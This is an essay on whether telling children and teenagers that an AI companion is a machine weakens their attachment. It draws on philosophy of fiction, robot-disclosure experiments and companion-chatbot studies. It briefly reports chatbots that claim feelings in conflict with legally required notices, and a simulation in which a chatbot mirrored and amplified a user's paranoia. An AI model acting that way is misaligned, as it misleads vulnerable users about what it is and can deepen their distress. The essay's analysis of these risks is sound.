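People cry over characters in novels and flinch at monsters in films, knowing perfectly well that neither exists. Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction, and Colin Radford started the modern debate about it in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* sets it out as three claims:

1. We have genuine emotions about fictional characters.
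2. We do not believe that these characters exist.
3. We can have genuine emotions only about things we believe to exist.

Each claim sounds reasonable, but they can't all be true.

An AI companion needs a slightly different version of the puzzle, because the program does exist. Suppose the girl with Luna feels guilty about deleting the app. She doesn't believe that Luna can be hurt, yet feeling guilty about hurting something seems to require believing that it can be hurt. People who expect awareness to protect her rely on this link, because it implies that her guilt should go away when she stops believing that Luna can be hurt.

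### What philosophers have proposed

Radford thought that our feelings about fiction are real but irrational. He pointed out that when we learn a heart-wrenching story was a lie, we stop grieving and may feel embarrassed, yet fiction moves us even though we know from the start that it isn't true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction*, he described fear of a film monster as a "brute" response that overrides what we know.

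If Radford is right, telling users the truth should affect some of them much more than others. A boy who thought his companion cared about him is like the listener who was lied to, so his feelings should fade when he learns that it doesn't. The truth should have much less effect on a boy who knew all along and grew fond of the companion anyway, because he has no false belief to correct.

Kendall Walton argued in 1978 that feelings about fiction aren't quite the emotions they seem to be. His example is Charles, who shrieks and clutches his chair when a green slime on the cinema screen heads towards him. Charles doesn't believe he is in danger, so Walton says he isn't really afraid. Walton calls his state quasi-fear and says it belongs to a game of make-believe. He compares Charles to a child who runs away screaming from a father pretending to be a monster, then comes straight back for more.

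On Walton's account, love for a companion should stay inside the game, affecting what the user types but not how much she sleeps or whether she sees her friends. At least one adult, Mike, doesn't fit this account, because he grieved after the game was over, when the Soulmate app closed and he lost the character Anne.

Noël Carroll objects that people can refuse to play a game, but he couldn't choose not to be horrified by *The Exorcist*. Viewers also can't make themselves fear a badly made monster. Alex Neill replies that Walton never said the feelings were faked, only that they don't amount to fear. This is a fair defence, but it makes Walton's theory less comforting for parents, because a teenager who stays up until two loses the same sleep whether the feeling is love or quasi-love.

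A few philosophers say instead that absorbed readers and viewers briefly believe in the story. If that were true of companion users, reminders that they are talking to an AI ought to work well, because they would break the illusion. Radford objected that people who had really forgotten a story was fiction wouldn't enjoy being sad or scared, and would try to help the characters. Audiences at *Romeo and Juliet* don't try to save Mercutio from Tybalt.

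Radford's point about helping is much weaker for chatbots. A theatregoer can't do anything for Mercutio, but if Luna says she is sad, the girl can comfort her, and Luna will say she feels better. The girl would comfort Luna if she had forgotten that Luna is a chatbot, but she might also do it if she were playing along.

Peter Lamarque and Carroll think that a person can be moved by the thought of something without believing in it. In their view, a girl who reads "I missed you" and pictures somebody waiting for her will feel something, even if she would say that Luna is pretend. According to a related theory, stories make us think about real people, and our feelings are about those people. A teenager who cries while telling a companion about a friend who ignored her may be crying about the friend. A survey that counted emotional conversations as signs of attachment to the companion might be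 wrong to include this one.

### Automatic responses

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) proposed an explanation that also covers cases unrelated to fiction. One is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors must believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some are terrified. A newspaper reporter saw one woman gripping the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other.

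Gendler calls the state behind this fear an "alief", an automatic bundle of an impression, a feeling and a readiness to act, triggered by something the person sees or thinks about. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop produces fear and an urge to back away, even though visitors don't doubt the glass or forget that it is there. Something similar happened to Gendler when she left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash from a friend. While telling him that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it to put the money away.

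Gendler's most useful example for chatbots is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. The experimenter poured ordinary sugar into two bottles while the participant watched. The participant then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones. The experimenter sweetened one drink from each bottle. Participants were reluctant to drink the one made with the "not poison" sugar, although they had watched the sugar being poured and the label was true. An earlier version, in which the label said that the bottle held cyanide, had a somewhat stronger effect. Gendler argues that the word "cyanide" sets off the response even with "not" in front of it.

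If she is right, reading "I missed you" could produce warmth and an urge to reply even in someone who is quite sure that the AI didn't miss them. A notice at the top of the screen saying that the companion isn't a person might do little to prevent that. But this is a large extrapolation from an experiment on sugar, because avoiding poison is a much simpler response than being fond of somebody, and the experiment didn't involve a relationship.

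Gendler thinks people can't simply decide to get rid of an alief, the way they can drop a belief when they learn it is false. They can instead build new associations through habit, or avoid whatever triggers the response. She suspects, for example, that she could cross a glass bridge only with her eyes closed.

Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases. The girl who won't delete Luna may be having an automatic response, but she may also half believe that Luna would be sad, or want to keep the stories they wrote together. It would help a parent to find out which, because explaining how chatbots work could correct the half-belief but wouldn't make her want the stories any less.

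### Imagination and self-control

Children may also differ from adults in how well they manage their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarises a 2000 book by Paul Harris, the psychologist behind the imagined-creature box study. He argued that very young children are often overcome by emotions about things they imagine, such as a monster under the bed, even when they know these things aren't real. Older children and adults feel these emotions too, but can usually control them.

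If Harris is right, a four-year-old who is afraid of the monster and a ten-year-old who isn't may believe the same thing about it, and some of what looks like growing awareness may be growing self-control. Similarly, an older child might cope better than a younger one when an AI companion says something sad, without understanding the chatbot any better.

Self-control is still developing in adolescence, and it depends on the situation. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) reviews research showing that teenagers reason well in neutral conditions but are more inclined to take risks when emotions, immediate rewards or other people's reactions are involved. A late-night conversation with a companion can involve some form of all three. This research is about risk-taking, not chatbots, but it is a reason to be careful with surveys, because a fifteen-year-old who calmly ticks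 "it's just a program" in a classroom may be less calm when talking to a companion at midnight.

### Why a talking machine gets a social response

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers found that people follow social rules with computers without thinking about it. For example, people were polite to computers and applied ideas about gender to them. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, the researchers best known for this work, attributed this behavior to habits people form over a lifetime of dealing with other people. In their explanation, people use the same habits on anything that gives them a similar cue, even if they don't believe it is like a person.

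These habits may wear off. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, cite recent evidence that people now find desktop computers too ordinary to treat socially. The same could happen with chatbots, and the declining share of r/teenagers posts that discuss AI as if it had feelings would be consistent with that. But the old desktop computers could barely hold a conversation, which is probably the strongest cue to treat a machine socially, so the habits may last longer with chatbots.

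Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, explains that feelings persist because people see intentions even in things far less human than a chatbot. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as if they were alive and fighting, chasing or trying to escape. Language is a stronger signal of intention than movement, because normally only someone with something to communicate uses it. Even babies who can't talk yet treat communication as a sign that something acts on purpose, and they often give it more weight than whether the thing looks like a person or an animal.

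Reinecke also cites a study in which 67% of participants thought ChatGPT had at least some degree of consciousness. Unlike people who are polite to a computer, these participants may have sincerely believed it, so the result doesn't show that feelings persist when a person knows better.

People also become attached to media figures who don't know that they exist. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" for the one-sided relationships that audiences form with people on television and radio, which can feel meaningful and intimate. If people can bond with a newsreader who never answers them, knowing that a companion doesn't return their feelings is unlikely to be enough to prevent a bond. A companion also answers its user, which makes the relationship seem reciprocal in a way that television doesn't.

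#### Three reasons to see a mind

Social habits don't explain why some people attribute much more of a mind to machines than others do. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that anthropomorphism depends on three things, which Hwang and colleagues summarise:

- **Knowledge of people.** A person has ideas about human beings that could apply to the thing.
- **A wish to predict it.** She needs to deal with the thing effectively, and treating it as a person helps her guess what it will do.
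- **A need for company.** She lacks close connections with other people.

A nine-year-old knows a lot about people and very little about language models, so she explains the replies of Luna, her AI companion, as she would a friend's. If Luna's answers become short, "Luna is in a bad mood" is a quick explanation that also helps her decide what to do next. If she has no one to sit with at lunch, she also has a reason to want Luna to be real.

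Teaching a child how chatbots work gives her another way to explain an AI companion's replies. It may also help her predict them, although knowing that the model produces likely text won't help much in guessing what the companion will say about her new shoes. Such teaching doesn't make her less lonely, so the theory implies that lessons about AI will work least well for lonely children, the ones adults tend to worry about most.

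Some survey evidence fits this. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that 35% of children aged 9 to 17 in an Internet Matters survey said chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among vulnerable children, such as those with special educational needs or a health condition that needed professional help. She also cites research in which a more relational chatbot appealed most to teenagers who were stressed or anxious, or who got on less well with family and friends. But vulnerable children aren't necessarily lonely, and a child can say that something feels like talking to a friend without thinking it has a mind.

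### When the bond comes first

Becoming attached to a companion could lead a child to credit it with feelings, although the usual worry is that the mistaken belief comes first and causes the attachment. With toys, the attachment seems to come first. Gjersoe, Hall and Hood found in *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached* that children credit a toy with a mental life only when they are emotionally attached to it. If children simply thought that toys had minds, they would also say so about the ones they didn't love.

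One explanation for the link between children's attachment to a toy and their belief that it has a mind is that loving a toy rabbit leads a child to see it as someone who can be lonely. But a child might also come to love whichever rabbit seemed to have the most personality. Or she might have spent years inventing stories about one rabbit, and the stories could have led her both to love it and to believe it has a mind. The link doesn't show which explanation is right. Toys are silent, so the child has to imagine whatever mind a rabbit has. An AI companion tells the child about its feelings, which gives her a further reason to believe in them.

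Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, suggest that the two directions form a loop. A user who feels close to a chatbot treats it more like a person, the chatbot adapts its replies to match, and those replies strengthen both the closeness and the belief. They are mainly concerned with people who have mental health problems, not with children. They cite findings that people who use companion chatbots more also attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT, and that the heaviest ChatGPT users are more likely to see it as a friend, but these correlations would appear with or without a loop.

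The researchers also ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a higher or lower level of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that a chatbot can take on the attitude of whoever it is talking to, but a simulated user can't show how a real person would respond, let alone whether affection would grow the same way.

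If attachment does change belief, a child who understands that a companion is pretend may later become less sure of it. A girl who knew at nine that her companion Luna had no feelings might have doubts at ten, after a year of nightly conversations. A survey that found attached children more confused about chatbots would then be hard to interpret, because the attachment might have caused the confusion. To find out, researchers would have to question children before they first used a companion and repeat the questions as the relationship developed.

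### How attachment develops in adults

Nobody seems to have studied this in children. The closest study, by Hwang and colleagues, included only adults who already had AI companions. They first surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, whose average age was 35. They distinguished two capacities that a person might attribute to a companion. One was the capacity to feel, for example, fear, pain and joy. The other, which they call agency, was the capacity to think and act, including remembering, planning, communicating and recognising emotions.

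When the researchers considered all the users' impressions of their companions together, only agency, meaning how capable users thought the companion was, consistently predicted how strong the one-sided relationship was. These adults' bonds depended more on agency than on whether they thought the companion could feel. Users in stronger relationships engaged more with the companion, and those who engaged more were more attached and dependent. This is a problem for the idea that awareness protects users, because a person can know that a chatbot is pretend and still correctly believe that it remembers her birthday and communicates well. But everyone answered all the questions at one time, so attached users may have rated their companions as more capable because they were attached.

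The researchers then invited some of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a GPT-4.1 chatbot with no character or appearance. They instructed it to be an AI companion and to listen, and it could draw on the previous weeks' chats. Each week the participants rated it on the same scales, most of which had seven points. The table shows how much lower they rated it than their own companion.

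| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Capacity to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Distress they would expect if cut off from it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Study Bot started well, probably because people brought expectations from their own companions. It disappointed them in the second week and then recovered. By the fourth week, these adults had apparently become nearly as attached to Study Bot as to their own companions, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. They still thought Study Bot was much less able to feel, and that difference hadn't narrowed.

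That is the best evidence so far that attachment can grow without belief growing to match, but it has weak points. The number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the fourth, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked Study Bot. The table shows only differences, so it doesn't show how attached anyone was at the start. Participants still found their own companions much harder to replace than Study Bot, and expected to miss them more. A 35-year-old who already has a Replika may also take to a new chatbot much faster than a twelve-year-old who has never had one.

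### What knowing may still do

The woman on the Skywalk was frightened, but she had walked out onto it. Gendler imagines having to cross a glass bridge to save her child. She would still hesitate and shudder, but she would cross because she believes the bridge is safe. She also discusses the philosopher H. H. Price's example of a man who always steps into the road to avoid walking under ladders. When he is about to miss his train, he sees the ladder and goes under it without hesitating.

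Knowing that a companion is pretend might change what a child does without changing what she feels. A girl may feel that Luna loves her and still go to her mother when she has a fever, or put the phone down when she is tired. A study that measured only how close she felt to Luna would miss this effect. If dual awareness protects children at all, this effect on behavior seems the most plausible way. It would also fit the Common Sense Media survey, in which very few children said they would take their feelings to a chatbot first, although children don't always do what they say they would.

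A result from Hwang and colleagues may show such a limit. Their participants told Study Bot less intimate things than they told their own companions, perhaps because they were giving the chats to the researchers each week. If so, knowing who would read the chats held them back, whatever they felt about the chatbot. But the difference shrank from 0.96 in the first week to 0.54 in the fourth. People normally open up as they get to know someone, and the participants seem to have done so even though the researchers were still collecting the chats.

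Awareness probably has most influence when a lot is at stake and the decision is obvious, as it is for a mother on a bridge. Price's man presumably went back to avoiding ladders the next day, when less was at stake. A teenager who stays up with a companion makes dozens of decisions to send one more message, and none of them seems important enough to make her stop and think about what she is talking to.

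Whether awareness makes a child more careful about advice may also depend on what she knows. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people answered general knowledge questions with a chatbot's help. How much the chatbot changed their minds depended more on how intelligent they thought it was than on how conscious they thought it was. A child who knows that Luna feels nothing could still take Luna's advice about medicine because she thinks Luna is clever, so knowing that Luna is often wrong would protect her better.

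## What changes when a child is told the companion is a machine

Researchers can test whether knowing that a companion is a machine weakens a child's attachment to it by telling some children, chosen at random, and not others. Most researchers who have done this used robots, not chatbots. They usually measured closeness, a feeling of connection that could grow into friendship, and trust, the belief that the robot is honest and well-meaning.

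People attribute more human traits to a robot in the room than to one on a screen, according to research that van Straten and colleagues cite, so it may be harder for a child to recognize that a robot is a machine than that a chatbot is. But the robots had a limited set of things to say, and a child's unexpected answer could expose that limit. This happens much less with current AI companions.

### Explaining how the robot works

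Van Straten's team describes two early attempts to tell children the truth about robots, neither of which did much to change how the children saw them. Turkle and colleagues let children play with a robot, then explained the technology and let the children control it, but the children still felt it was a companion. Bumby and Dautenhahn let children watch someone program a robot and explained how it worked, but the children still thought it had feelings and free will.

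Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, varied only how an adult introduced a robot to children. The 22 children, aged 3 to 7, met Tega, a fluffy robot that a researcher secretly operated. The adult told some of the children to explain the game to "your new friend". With the others, she called Tega "it" and said the robot would give directions. Each child then played with Tega for about ten minutes.

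The two groups gave similar answers afterwards. Overall, 94% said Tega could be their friend, all said it could be happy, and 70% said it could be sad. Yet 84% said a person had made it. One child said that we can't own the robot and "must share it".

The two groups behaved differently in a few ways. Children who had heard the machine-like introduction looked at Tega more while viewing odd pictures with it (46% of the time, against 34%) but less during one turn of a sorting game (20% against 49%). These differences point in opposite directions, and the researchers compared many behaviours, so chance could easily explain them. With only 22 children, the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect. The adult also never said that Tega had no feelings, so the children had no new reason to doubt that it could be sad.

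### Fourteen interruptions

Earlier researchers had told children how a robot was built. Van Straten's team suspected that this wouldn't change children's views of the robot's mind, because a child might believe both that people built it and that it has a mind. For their 2020 experiment, the team therefore told children which human abilities the robot lacked.

Each of 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An adult sat with them and interrupted 14 times, which is more than once a minute. With half of the children, she used the interruptions to explain what Nao lacked:

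- After Nao asked for the child's favourite colour, she said that robots have no favourites, because "machines don't like or dislike anything".
- After Nao mentioned being happy about winning a match, she said that it was made of plastic and wires and couldn't be happy or sad.
- She turned Nao to face the wrong way and pointed out that it carried on without noticing.

The other children heard unrelated facts of about the same length, about subjects such as football and fairy tales. Nao behaved the same way with both groups and never claimed to have human abilities.

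Another researcher then asked the children how much they agreed with various statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect size in the table, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in scores associated with a child's group. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Average score out of 5 | Heard unrelated facts | Heard what Nao lacks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
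| Nao has a mind (thinks for itself, can be happy or angry) | 3.53 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| Nao is like a person, not a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 | 0.54 |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 0.32 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.08 |
| Being with Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.03 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.01 |

The difference in closeness was small enough to be due to chance, but the other differences weren't. The result for Nao's mind is probably inflated, because the statements used to measure it closely matched what the adult had just said. The team anticipated this and included the second, more general measure as a check.

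The children who heard what Nao lacked mostly rejected the idea that it could think for itself, but they still tended to agree that talking to it had felt like talking to a real person. They showed this dual awareness right after hearing the correct information. On a separate scale from human to machine, they placed Nao nearer the middle than the machine end.

Trust also varied much more among the children who had heard what Nao lacked. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread around the average, was 0.94 in that group and 0.53 in the other. Some children may have lost a lot of trust while others lost none. Part of the difference may be because the other group's scores were crowded near the top of the scale.

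The closeness questions asked whether Nao was a friend, the child felt comfortable around it and the two were a good match. Van Straten's team points out that children of this age also feel close to pets, television characters and favourite toys, so they may not need to think of a robot as human to feel close to it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out some loss of closeness. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations suggests that the true effect could be anything from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of nearly 0.4. The study had enough children to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

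### When the robot tells the child itself

The team had chosen the adult as the speaker because children would find her more credible, and because a robot that explained its own nature might seem to have self-knowledge, which would undermine the message. In later experiments, the robot gave the explanation itself.

*The wizard and I* (2022) studied 168 children aged 7 to 10 who met the robot Nao. The researchers independently varied whether the children knew that a person was operating Nao and whether Nao described itself. Children who knew about the operator thought Nao was less autonomous and less human-like. Those who heard Nao describe itself thought it was less like them. But neither changed how close the children felt to Nao or how much they trusted it.

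Knowing about Nao's operator is an odd comparison for what a chatbot user needs to know, because the child learns that an adult is choosing the robot's words, while a notice on an AI companion tells users that there is no person behind it. A child who knows about the operator may feel close to Nao partly because of that adult.

*Transparent robots* (2023) reported the clearest effect on closeness. In that study, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot, which explained to one group that it was a machine and lacked human psychological abilities. These children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than the children who didn't hear the explanation.

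Van Straten's team had wondered whether children trusted Nao less in the 2020 study because it seemed to have hidden something that the adult then revealed. But trust also fell in the 2023 experiment, where the robot volunteered the information, so concealment can't be the whole explanation. Children may trust a machine less once they stop thinking of it as someone who means well.

### Why telling them may work

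The 2023 researchers also tested a possible reason for the effect, using a method called mediation analysis. They asked whether the explanation reduced closeness by first making the robot seem less human. An analysis like this divides an effect into two parts:

**total effect = direct effect + (a × b)**

Here *a* is how much the explanation changes anthropomorphism, and *b* is how much closeness changes with each point of anthropomorphism among children who were told the same thing. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the explanation's effect on closeness that passes through anthropomorphism, and the rest is the direct effect.

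As an invented example, suppose the explanation lowers a child's anthropomorphism score by 1 point, and each point of anthropomorphism is associated with 0.3 more points of closeness. The indirect effect, through anthropomorphism, is then −0.3. If the explanation lowers closeness by 0.35 points in total, the direct effect is the remaining −0.05, so nearly all of the effect passes through anthropomorphism.

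In the real experiment, anthropomorphism mediated the effects on both closeness and trust. Children's sense of how similar the robot was to them mediated only the effect on closeness. That makes sense, because children often choose friends who are like them but can trust a doctor who isn't. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, an earlier review, had found virtually no research on how children's thoughts and feelings during an encounter affect closeness and trust, so even this one result was an advance.

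The link between seeing the robot as human and feeling close to it is weaker evidence than the result for closeness itself, because the researchers could randomly assign who heard the explanation but not who saw the robot as human. A child might have described the robot as more machine-like because they disliked it. Earlier research on toys raises the same problem, because children mostly credit a toy with a mind when they already love it.

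The 2020 figures also suggest that anthropomorphism doesn't always affect closeness so much. Anthropomorphism fell by 1.3 or 1.9 points, depending on the measure. If closeness had fallen by 0.3 points for each of those points, it would have dropped by about 0.4 or 0.6, but it dropped by only 0.14. Either anthropomorphism had a smaller effect than that, or something about the adult's interruptions made up for the loss. For example, the children may have enjoyed watching her turn Nao round and make it talk to the wall.

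Researchers found a related result for AI companions, though they didn't tell users anything about what the companion was. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants did this daily, and chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. But those who most wanted social connection saw more human traits in the chatbot, and those who saw more human traits reported that it affected their dealings with people more. If that link is causal, making a companion seem less human would reduce its influence on a user's social life, good or bad.

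### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several respects at once, so it is hard to say which one produced the fall in closeness in 2023.

| | Children | What they heard or saw | Closeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kory Westlund and colleagues | 22, aged 3–7 | An adult introduced the robot as a friend or a machine | No difference in answers about friendship | Not measured |
| van Straten and colleagues | 144, aged 8–9 | An adult explained what the robot lacked | No clear change | Fell |
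| *The wizard and I* | 168, aged 7–10 | Someone was operating the robot, or it described itself | No change | No change |
| *Transparent robots* | 276, aged 8–10 | The robot explained what it lacked and that it was a machine | Fell | Fell |

What the children were told explains the results for trust fairly well. Trust fell in the two experiments where they heard that the robot lacked human psychological abilities, but not in the one about the operator and the robot's self-description. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) also found that children respond to what kind of mind a robot has. They showed 287 children aged 6 to 9 identical-looking robots and described each as having the ability to think and perceive, social and emotional abilities, bodily abilities, or none of these. Children began to distinguish between the robots between the ages of 7 and 8, and the differences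 in their judgments grew with age. They trusted the robot that could think over the one with social and emotional abilities for a factual question, but not for a social question. Most of the children who met Tega were younger than the age at which these differences appeared, so a better explanation might not have affected them either.

The difference in sample size may be enough to explain the different results for closeness. Closeness also fell slightly in the 2020 experiment, and the 2023 experiment had almost twice as many children, so it was more likely to detect a small effect. But even its 276 children would probably have been too few to detect a fall as small as the one in 2020, so the effect in 2023 was most likely larger.

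The speaker may account for some of that. A child can ignore an adult who keeps interrupting a game, or even take the robot's side. It is harder to ignore the robot, which the child may see as a friend, when it says that it has no feelings. Children respond to what robots disclose. In *Can You Help Me* (2026), a study of 100 children aged 6 to 10, children felt closer to an emotional robot that asked them for help with a problem than to an emotional one that didn't. To find out how much the speaker matters, researchers would have to compare the same explanation from an adult and from the robot in a single experiment.

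Much of what the adult said in 2020 would also be untrue of a modern chatbot. She told children that Nao couldn't make up a riddle or respond when they said whatever came to mind. To demonstrate this, she had the child give Nao an unexpected answer, such as "pizza" when it had asked about chips and pancakes, which Nao couldn't handle. An AI companion could respond to that answer. If a parent said "it's only a computer, it can't really answer you", the child would quickly see that this was wrong. The parent would do better to explain why a program can answer so well and still not miss anyone.

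### Two chatbots and a group project

The robot experiments provide no evidence about teenagers. The best evidence on this age group comes from *I am here for you*, the December 2025 study in which most adolescents preferred a chatbot with a relational style. The study included 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and 58% of the adolescents had used a companion app such as Character.AI or Replika.

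The adolescents read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas for a group project. The relational chatbot said that it cared, that it was proud of her and that "I've got your back no matter what happens". The transparent one said that AI doesn't experience feelings, then described what "many students" feel and what research shows. Both encouraged her to speak to the group again. The adolescents rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after each conversation.

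| | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.25 for closeness, 0.04 for likeability and about 0.02 for both human-likeness and trust. These figures are hard to compare. The gap in human-likeness was nearly as large as the gap in closeness, but its effect size was less than a tenth as big. This may be because the statistical models differed in which characteristics of the adolescents they adjusted for, such as age or gender.

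This also affects the study's most encouraging conclusion, that adolescents found both chatbots similarly helpful. They probably found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful, though it still scored well, at 3.88. The difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically reliable after adjustment (an effect size of 0.01), but the unadjusted gap was larger than the one for trust, and with 284 adolescents a gap of that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

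#### Who preferred the relational chatbot

The researchers also compared adolescents according to which chatbot they preferred, using scales on which the average young person scores 50 and most score between 40 and 60. Those who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9, as rated by parents). They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). They had poorer peer relationships than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. The groups didn't differ reliably in symptoms of depression, and the evidence on social isolation was weak.

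The researchers conclude that the relational style especially appeals to vulnerable adolescents, but the scores support a milder claim. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were about as anxious as the average young person, while those who preferred the transparent one were unusually calm. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot. Because the study measured everything at one time, it cannot show whether poor relationships draw teenagers to warm chatbots.

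The 67% preference for the relational bot excludes 27 adolescents who didn't want to chat with either bot and four who weren't sure. About 60% of all 284 adolescents chose the relational one.

#### A disclaimer and a dry manner

Because the two chatbots differed in several ways, the study can't show what the disclaimer did by itself. The transparent chatbot mentioned only once that AI has no feelings. Otherwise it was just more formal, and a human counsellor who repeatedly cited what "many students" feel might have scored badly for closeness too. The student's lines also differed, describing the day as "awful" to one chatbot and saying it "wasn't good" to the other. A fairer test would include a chatbot that was warm and funny but also said it had no feelings. Several adolescents did say they appreciated the transparent chatbot's honesty.

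The adolescents were also reading about someone else's problem, so when they rated a chatbot as "emotionally close", they may have been describing its manner towards the student rather than a bond they felt themselves. In the robot experiments, researchers at least had each child meet the robot and asked whether it felt like a friend to her.

### Reminders required by law

A New York law requires companion chatbots to notify users at least once every three hours that no human is replying and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026). California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more narrowly on minors.

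The New York wording covers two of the three parts of awareness but leaves out the company's control, which is probably the part young users understand least.

The robot experiments give this choice of wording limited support. Explaining what a robot lacked had more effect than explaining how it worked, but the adult in the 2020 experiment interrupted to explain 14 times in about 12 minutes. At that rate a child would hear about 210 explanations in three hours, while the law requires one reminder. An app's notice may also be easier to ignore than an adult sitting beside the child.

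Commercial companions can also contradict the notice. In the 2020 study, Nao never claimed to have feelings, so nothing it said conflicted with the adult's explanations. But an app might display a notice that Luna can't feel human emotion, and Luna might then say she was lonely all afternoon. The experiments don't show which a child would believe. A rule about what the companion may say would avoid the conflict, but that is a different kind of rule from one requiring a notice.

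### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in February 2026 that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may not work and could hurt some of them. Their opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* draws on other people's research and does not test reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper, and Campos-Castillo explained her view to Higley.

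Their main objection is that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, and become attached anyway. This is a good reason not to expect reminders to prevent all attachment, but it is weaker evidence that reminders have no effect. Studies of people in these relationships miss anyone who remembered that the chatbot was a machine, lost interest and left, so awareness could put off many users and still be common among those who remain.

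Reminding children that a companion is a machine could strengthen their attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them at school, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. A notice that the companion isn't human might therefore encourage a child to tell it more.

Both steps are plausible, but this argument is hard to reconcile with the main objection. If users already know that the companion isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide. It could encourage them to confide only by bringing that fact to mind at the right moment, and it might then also remind them of reasons to log off. Some users may confide more while others log off, but only a trial could establish this.

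Their third concern is distress. Some people feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human. Laestadius says that a reminder could make someone who already feels isolated lonelier, by telling them that their one source of support isn't a person. A user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) said that when they felt low and wanted to chat with a bot, they would remember that it was "entirely fictitious" and end up "doubling down on loneliness". This is one person's account, and no on-screen notice prompted the thought, but it shows that the effect is possible.

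The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its own world. Campos-Castillo says that one young person who died expressed this wish in their last message. The case is a strong reason to be careful about what a chatbot displays to a user in crisis, though it doesn't show that a reminder would have increased the danger. The researchers suggest working out when reminders should pause as well as when they should appear.

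#### What can be said for the laws

Lawmakers expect reminders that a companion is a machine to make users less dependent, according to UW-Milwaukee. The 2023 robot experiment offers some support for this, at least for children aged 8 to 10 who are told by the machine itself. Laestadius's criticism concerns people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". That describes most teenagers with AI companions, but perhaps not a six-year-old who thinks a talking panda gets sad.

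Some older users also lose track of what is pretend. Another person in *The Rise of AI Companions* wrote that their attachment had once reached "a borderline delusional level", when the characters seemed more real and sentient than intended. A reminder might have helped that person but hurt the one who felt lonelier on remembering that the bot was fictitious. A rule that requires the same reminder every three hours for both of them can't account for their different reactions.

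Another argument for reminders doesn't depend on attachment. Users are entitled to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change how they feel. This is a good reason to tell them clearly at the start that the companion is a machine and to answer truthfully whenever they ask, but a weaker reason to keep reminding a seventeen-year-old every few hours when she has never doubted it.

### Less closeness is not the same as less harm

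Even if a reminder made young users feel a little less close to their companions, that wouldn't show that it protected them. The children in the Amsterdam experiments met a robot once, in a setting the researchers controlled, and didn't have it with them at bedtime. The researchers didn't measure whether the children slept less or neglected their friends, and one short meeting is very unlikely to have caused either.

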